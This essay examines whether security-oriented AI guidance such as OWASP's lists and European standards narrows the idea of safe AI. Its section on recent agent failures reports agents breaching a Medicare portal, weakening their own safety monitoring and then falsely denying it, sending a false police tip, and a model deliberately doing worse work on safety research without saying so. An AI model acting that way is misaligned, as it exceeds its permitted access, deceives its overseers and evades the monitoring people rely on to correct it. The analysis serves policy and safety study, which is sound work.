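The AI Exchange is clearly more open than CEN and CENELEC. It publishes its contributors' names and its editing history, while their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that she found no maladministration but called for more openness. The Court's 2024 ruling covers finished standards.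 In an April letter, the Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and participant lists, the records that would show who proposed what.

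## Whether this spread narrows the idea of safe AI

Officials borrowed from practitioners in several of the seven cases. The narrowing thesis is the stronger claim that companies and governments now pay less attention to failures that involve no attacker than they would have if security practitioners had not written the early guidance. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers can test the thesis only by checking its predictions.

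The claim that this spread narrows the idea of safe AI could apply to a single document, a company or a whole country's rules. Documents that concentrate on attackers are easy to find, but they are weak evidence because other documents may cover the remaining risks. A company that relies only on such a document has a gap, and the gap is worse when all of a country's rules concentrate on attackers.

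### How an early lead becomes lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) modelled lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. People choose between two technologies one at a time, in random order, and some naturally prefer each. But both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Someone who naturally prefers technology B will still choose A once:

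A's lead in adopters > natural preference for B ÷ value added by each earlier adopter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies are choosing between a checklist about attacks and a broader one. A company that worries mainly about accidents values the broad checklist at 10 and the attack checklist at 6. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a checklist's value, because trained staff, testing tools and ready-made answers become easier to find. Once the attack checklist leads by more than 40 adopters (4 ÷ 0.1), even this company will choose it, as will every later company, so the lead keeps growing. If enough of the first companies happen to worry mainly about attacks, the attack checklist could win even if most later companies would have preferred the broad one when both were equally popular.

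OWASP's lists have increasing returns of this kind, since testing firms build tools around the headings and sellers save their answers for reuse. But people in Arthur's model can choose only one technology, while a company can use OWASP's list for attacks and something else for accidents. The lists can crowd out broader work only by using up something scarce, such as money or managers' attention. Crosswalks between frameworks also weaken lock-in by making it easier to switch.

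If lock-in has happened, we would expect the categories to stay the same when the evidence changes, funding to favour work on attacks, and failures without an attacker to remain neglected even after people know they cause harm. All of these could have other causes, so a convincing case would also need evidence that people don't change because switching is difficult.

### Have the categories and the money stayed with attacks?

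Eight of the ten categories in OWASP's 2023 list for language models remain in the 2026 edition, some under new names. Lock-in could explain this stability, but so could the short interval and the fact that most of the problems persist. OWASP has also reordered the list freely, moving excessive agency from eighth place to third. Its older list for web applications gives more reason for concern, because OWASP took eighteen years to add insecure design to it.

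Organisations have also continued to publish broader alternatives. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* covers both security and safety, and identifies gaps in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, including harmful content and the coordination of AI agents. It also points out that ATLAS relies on documented attacks. This keeps speculation out of the catalogue but also excludes accidents, however often they happen.

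*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) combines security, privacy, fairness and reliability in one taxonomy. It claims wider coverage than either ATLAS or OWASP's list, and concludes that academics favour novel attacks while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice. That conclusion supports the thesis, but it carries less weight because the paper is promoting a rival taxonomy. Companies therefore have alternatives to OWASP's list, but nobody seems to have published adoption figures that would show whether its head start keeps companies from using them.

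The evidence about money is even weaker. OWASP's expanded product directory has three views: generative AI security, agentic security, and red teaming. A buyer looking for a fairness audit would probably have to search elsewhere. But this doesn't show that the list diverted money from fairness, since a startup that sells filters for prompt injection might never have sold anything else.

No published budgets or staffing figures appear to separate work on attacks from work on accidents, either at companies or at government AI institutes. A useful survey would ask companies what they spent on each before and after they adopted a questionnaire based on OWASP's list. If the thesis is right, spending on reliability and fairness would fall after adoption, or at least grow more slowly than at similar companies that hadn't adopted one. If spending on both kinds of work grew equally, the list probably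 drew attention to AI risks in general.

### Do practitioners neglect failures without an attacker?

The best evidence of neglect is the 2026 list, in which practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom although it was near the top in the incident record. The draft European security standard also defines cybersecurity in terms of malicious third parties, but that definition comes from the AI Act, so it is weak evidence of practitioners' influence.

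OWASP's own text is broader than its reputation suggests, as it also covers failures that involve no attacker. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists both badly written but harmless prompts and prompt injection as common triggers. The project's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes a company that offers an inaccurate medical chatbot, harms patients and loses a lawsuit. OWASP stresses that this breakdown "did not require a malicious attacker".

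OWASP's examples focus more on attacks than its definitions do. In its example of excessive agency, a malicious email hijacks a mailbox assistant. It gives two examples of misinformation. One is the medical chatbot. In the other, attackers notice that coding assistants keep recommending software packages that don't exist, then publish malicious packages under those names. Two of the three examples therefore involve an attacker, and OWASP lists even the medical chatbot under "Example Attack Scenarios". A developer who skims the examples could easily miss that both entries also cover accidents.

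Some of OWASP's readers wanted more on accidents. Before the second edition, the project surveyed its followers and received more than 100 responses, about three quarters of them from newcomers or followers who were becoming more active. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, Mello quotes project leader Steve Wilson as "surprised that security people wanted more advice about things like safety and bias". Wilson explained that these subjects had not traditionally been part of security people's job, but people were now asking them to help.

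The survey counts against the idea that security staff care only about attackers. It doesn't show how common the request was, because Wilson gave no figure and the respondents chose to take part. It also suggests how the idea of safe AI could narrow inside a company. If managers make the security team responsible for bias because nobody else is, the team will probably start with the guidance it already knows.

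Wilson expected OWASP to offer more advice on both subjects. The 2025 edition listed biased training data as one cause of misinformation but had no separate entry for discrimination. OWASP put its fuller advice on fairness in its testing guide.

### Would OWASP's advice have stopped recent agent failures?

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not find out until September. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety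 monitoring and one agent then falsely denied doing so.

Anthropic had similar trouble in July, when its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a less visible failure. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, framing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work.

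The table matches each failure with the closest entry in OWASP's list for language models.

| Failure | Closest entry | Would OWASP's advice have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaches the Medicare portal | Excessive agency | Probably, if OpenAI had limited which sites it could reach |
| Agents weaken their own monitoring | Excessive agency | Yes, if they had no permission to change the monitoring |
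| An agent denies having done so | Misinformation | Partly, since OWASP advises checking a model's claims |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Excessive agency | Yes, if a person had to approve each submission |
| Astra does worse work on safety research | None fits well | Very little |

The heading "excessive agency" is broad enough to fit almost any agent that does something harmful, so matching an incident to it afterwards is weak evidence that the list would have prevented the harm. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as those that run any command or fetch any web page, but a general research agent may need them. Even without the volunteers' list, OpenAI would have known that agents can be dangerous, so the problem was more likely the difficulty of limiting a useful agent than ignorance of the risk.

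The clearest gap in OWASP's list is GPT-6 Astra's underperformance. The entry on excessive agency covers systems that can do too much, but Astra stayed within its permissions and did less than it could. The entry on misinformation would apply if Astra had presented poor work as its best effort, but checking the facts in its answer might not reveal that it could have done better. OpenAI found the problem by comparing Astra's performance on similar tasks that were described differently, and OWASP doesn't recommend this test in either entry.

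How to classify the Medicare breach also depends on whose system is in question. The people running the portal suffered an intrusion, which ordinary security is meant to stop, while OpenAI had an agent that failed without being attacked. A security standard that covers only the risk of outsiders compromising an AI system would miss the risk that the system might break into someone else's.

These cases come from companies that chose to disclose them, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are compared with attacks. But they show that accidents involving agents can be serious enough to belong in any general account of safe AI.

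### Narrow standards and broader rules

Lin and colleagues would not object to a security standard that covers only attacks. They want to keep AI safety and AI security distinct so that researchers can use suitable methods and funders can see which risks they are paying to reduce. By their account, the term "AI safety" became prominent from the mid-2000s through concern about hypothetical AI with very general abilities. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential later paper, concentrated on accidents and treated security as a separate but related field. Researchers were therefore already studying accidents, and had built up a literature on them, when OWASP's volunteers started work.

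Lin and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the fields apart has a drawback. Explaining how a model works helps people find its errors but may also reveal weaknesses to attackers, and training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users. A team responsible only for security could improve its own results while making the product worse, so someone has to be responsible for the whole product.

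The AI Act partly solves this by using separate standards for different duties. The European committee that drafted the security standard also wrote CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, so a harm counts whether or not anyone intended it. Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse, which the draft says "can be intentional or unintentional" and can result from interaction with other AI systems.

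Under this draft, the company behind a recruitment tool that ranks women lower would have to identify the risk, decide whether it was acceptable, reduce it and keep monitoring it after the sale. The draft does not set an acceptable level of risk, and the company would choose its own objective criteria, which could be lenient. But it would have these duties even if nobody had hacked the tool.

The committee's quality management standard, which CEN-CENELEC approved in June 2026, covers human oversight and data quality as well as cybersecurity. Together, these documents are strong evidence that European standards treat safe AI as more than AI that withstands attackers.

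The defence is weaker for the email assistant. The standards support duties for high-risk systems, and an ordinary email assistant is unlikely to count as one. The risk management draft is also not meant for risks to organisations, and it covers data loss only where this could affect people's health, safety or rights. A company whose assistant deletes its supplier correspondence might get no help from it. For everyday products like this, voluntary security guidance may be the most detailed advice a buyer sees, so an omission there matters more.

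### How much official attention goes to attacks?

The most detailed coverage study is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 684 proposed and enacted American federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of 24 risks, they recorded whether a document left it out, mentioned it briefly or described specific measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph. The table gives some of the results.

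| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 (39%) | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 |
| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 (12%) | 24 |
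| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Officials mention security more often than any other risk, which fits the narrowing thesis. But only 73 documents cover security in detail, compared with 107 for governance failure, and security is barely ahead of transparency and robustness. Documents that mention discrimination are about twice as likely to cover it in detail as documents that mention security are to cover security that way. Hung and colleagues give the example of documents that require a plan for security weaknesses but include no criteria for judging it. Much of the attention to attacks may therefore be shallow.

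Four of the 24 risk categories clearly depend on someone's deliberate act: attacks on AI systems, the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, fraud, and large-scale disinformation or surveillance. These make up 17% of the categories, but 28% of all mentions and 29% of the detailed coverage. Adding privacy, which people can breach on purpose or by accident, raises the shares of mentions and detailed coverage to 35% each. American officials give deliberate harm more than an equal share of attention, but most of their attention goes to other risks.

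The gaps are still serious. Only 38 documents mention AI pursuing its own goals and only nine mention risks from several agents interacting. The recent agent failures make both risks look more urgent. Practitioners' lists are hard to blame for the pattern, because officials also neglect environmental harm and the effects of AI on jobs. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials find it easier to address risks that fit established legal categories than risks where people disagree about values, the harm is technically complex or nobody is clearly responsible.

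The study's figures may understate protection against bias. They come from an archive called AGORA, which generally leaves out laws that apply to AI only because they apply to everyone. Discrimination law, for example, can protect a job applicant from a biased hiring tool without mentioning AI. The study also counts a failed bill as much as a law in force.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the classifications. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, which is a small test. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to find coverage wherever a document uses governance language. The initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* extends the work to more than 1,000 documents, but most of those are also American, so it doesn't reliably represent governance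 worldwide.

None of these counts compares official attention before and after the practitioners' lists appeared, but the dated documents in AGORA would make that comparison possible. If the lists narrowed policy, the share of attention going to attacks should have risen after 2023, and risen most in documents that cite OWASP or use its wording. Researchers would need to allow for chatbots becoming popular at the same time, which gave officials new reasons to worry about both attacks and accidents.

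Roughly matched against the same catalogue, the ten entries in OWASP's 2026 list touch on five or six of the 24 risks, about a quarter at most, and most of the entries concern security or privacy. Broader frameworks also have large gaps. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the frameworks in an earlier collection mentioned on average only 34% of 23 risks, and the most complete mentioned 70%. A buyer who replaced OWASP's list with one of these would still need to check what it left out.

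### Why governments chose the word "security"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* justified the new name by citing the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

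Ten days later, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other parts of his department were handling bias, including through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge (Kyle, 2025). He also warned that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The institute would therefore stop working on bias but continue working on risks from the models themselves. Both kinds of failure can occur without an attacker, so the word "security" does not distinguish between them.

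Critics suspected a larger change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. Kyle insisted that the UK institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, which would mean the government had chosen that focus before it changed the name.

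In June 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing "safety" without adding "security". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" may narrow its work more than the new name does, because slow or uncertain harms are hard to demonstrate in advance. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, interpreted the change as a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

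Neither government mentioned OWASP or prompt injection in explaining its decision. Both mainly used "security" to mean national security, protecting a country from what people might do with AI, whereas OWASP's volunteers protect the software itself. A model that helps someone design a weapon is a national security problem even if nobody has tampered with it, while a prompt injection that deletes someone's mailbox is usually too minor to be one. The governments' use of the word is therefore weak evidence that they shared OWASP's ideas. The British institute did plan to draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which had used practitioners' work, but that plan came with the renaming and doesn't explain it.

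Public alarm explains some of the official interest in attacks better than borrowing does. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* observes that the American government acted on advanced models in 2026 only after a cybersecurity scare, while problems such as unfairness and effects on workers receive less urgent treatment. Officials have a reason to act immediately when a model can find thousands of software flaws, but rarely when a hiring tool is slightly unfair to each of a million applicants.

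### What AI companies count as safety

AI companies may have narrowed the idea of safety more than security volunteers did. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) ask why people believe companies' claims that their models are safe. Companies commonly train a model on human preferences between possible answers, red team it to find remaining faults, and repeat. Spelda and Stritecky argue that this makes better products but cannot guarantee safety, because people's preferences are inconsistent and no test can cover everything a general model might do.

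They compare the problem to testing ordinary software. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has more than a billion (2³⁰) possible paths, so testers can only try a sample and predict the rest. Prediction is harder for a language model because it accepts almost any text. They say companies use public commitments and visible routines to make up for what testing can't cover, and that officials came to treat those routines as sufficient, as in President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

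The argument about testing is strong, but the evidence that companies changed officials' minds is weaker. Spelda and Stritecky rely on public statements and policies and don't measure whether officials' beliefs changed. Biden's order also defined red teaming broadly enough to include faults that no attacker exploits. Spelda and Stritecky count training a model to give answers people like as a security practice, which is much broader than defending it against attack.

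If they are right, companies have narrowed safety to the faults that their own staff and testers can find in a model. That would leave out harms to people nobody consulted, a separate gap from the one between attacks and accidents. They propose using more small models for specific jobs, because developers could test a narrow range of tasks more thoroughly and involve the people affected. This might suit a recruitment tool, though a small model can still learn a company's past prejudices.

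*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related complaint from the viewpoint of safety engineering. Engineers of defence systems and critical infrastructure traditionally had to show that a system was reliable and robust in its intended use. AI companies now propose broad evaluations of a model's capabilities instead. Such an evaluation could show that a model answers chemistry questions well without showing whether it works reliably in a particular control room.

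On this point OWASP's volunteers are closer to the traditional engineers than the AI companies are. Wilson wants developers to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable limits around it. Wilson is writing about security, but an engineer would treat a valve that might be faulty in much the same way.

### Are attacks just easier to test?

Tests may concentrate on attacks because the results are simple. An email assistant either forwards the confidential file or doesn't, and one successful attack proves that the weakness exists. Unfairness usually takes many cases to establish. If a recruitment tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women, a tester would need about 1,440 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The tester would also have to decide what "equally qualified"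 means, which people may reasonably dispute.

Long-term harms are even harder to test for. For example, no one can test before release whether an assistant will gradually make employees worse at checking their own work. A company with a small testing budget might therefore prefer to test for attacks, even if it had never heard of OWASP.

But attacks on language models are more complicated than they look. Wilson told Mello that developers can get a yes-or-no answer about whether a program is open to SQL injection, but with a language model they have to ask how vulnerable it is. A prompt injection that works once in 200 attempts raises the same sampling problems as bias.

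Some accidents also take little time or equipment to test. Participants at DEF CON needed only a laptop and a few minutes to get chatbots to make arithmetic errors. A tester could give the email assistant a large, ordinary mailbox, ask it to tidy up and count what it deletes. Comparing the standard packages that testing firms sell would show whether they leave out such tests because they are difficult. If the packages routinely include the malicious email but not the ordinary mailbox, the more likely reasons are habit and what customers have learned to ask for.
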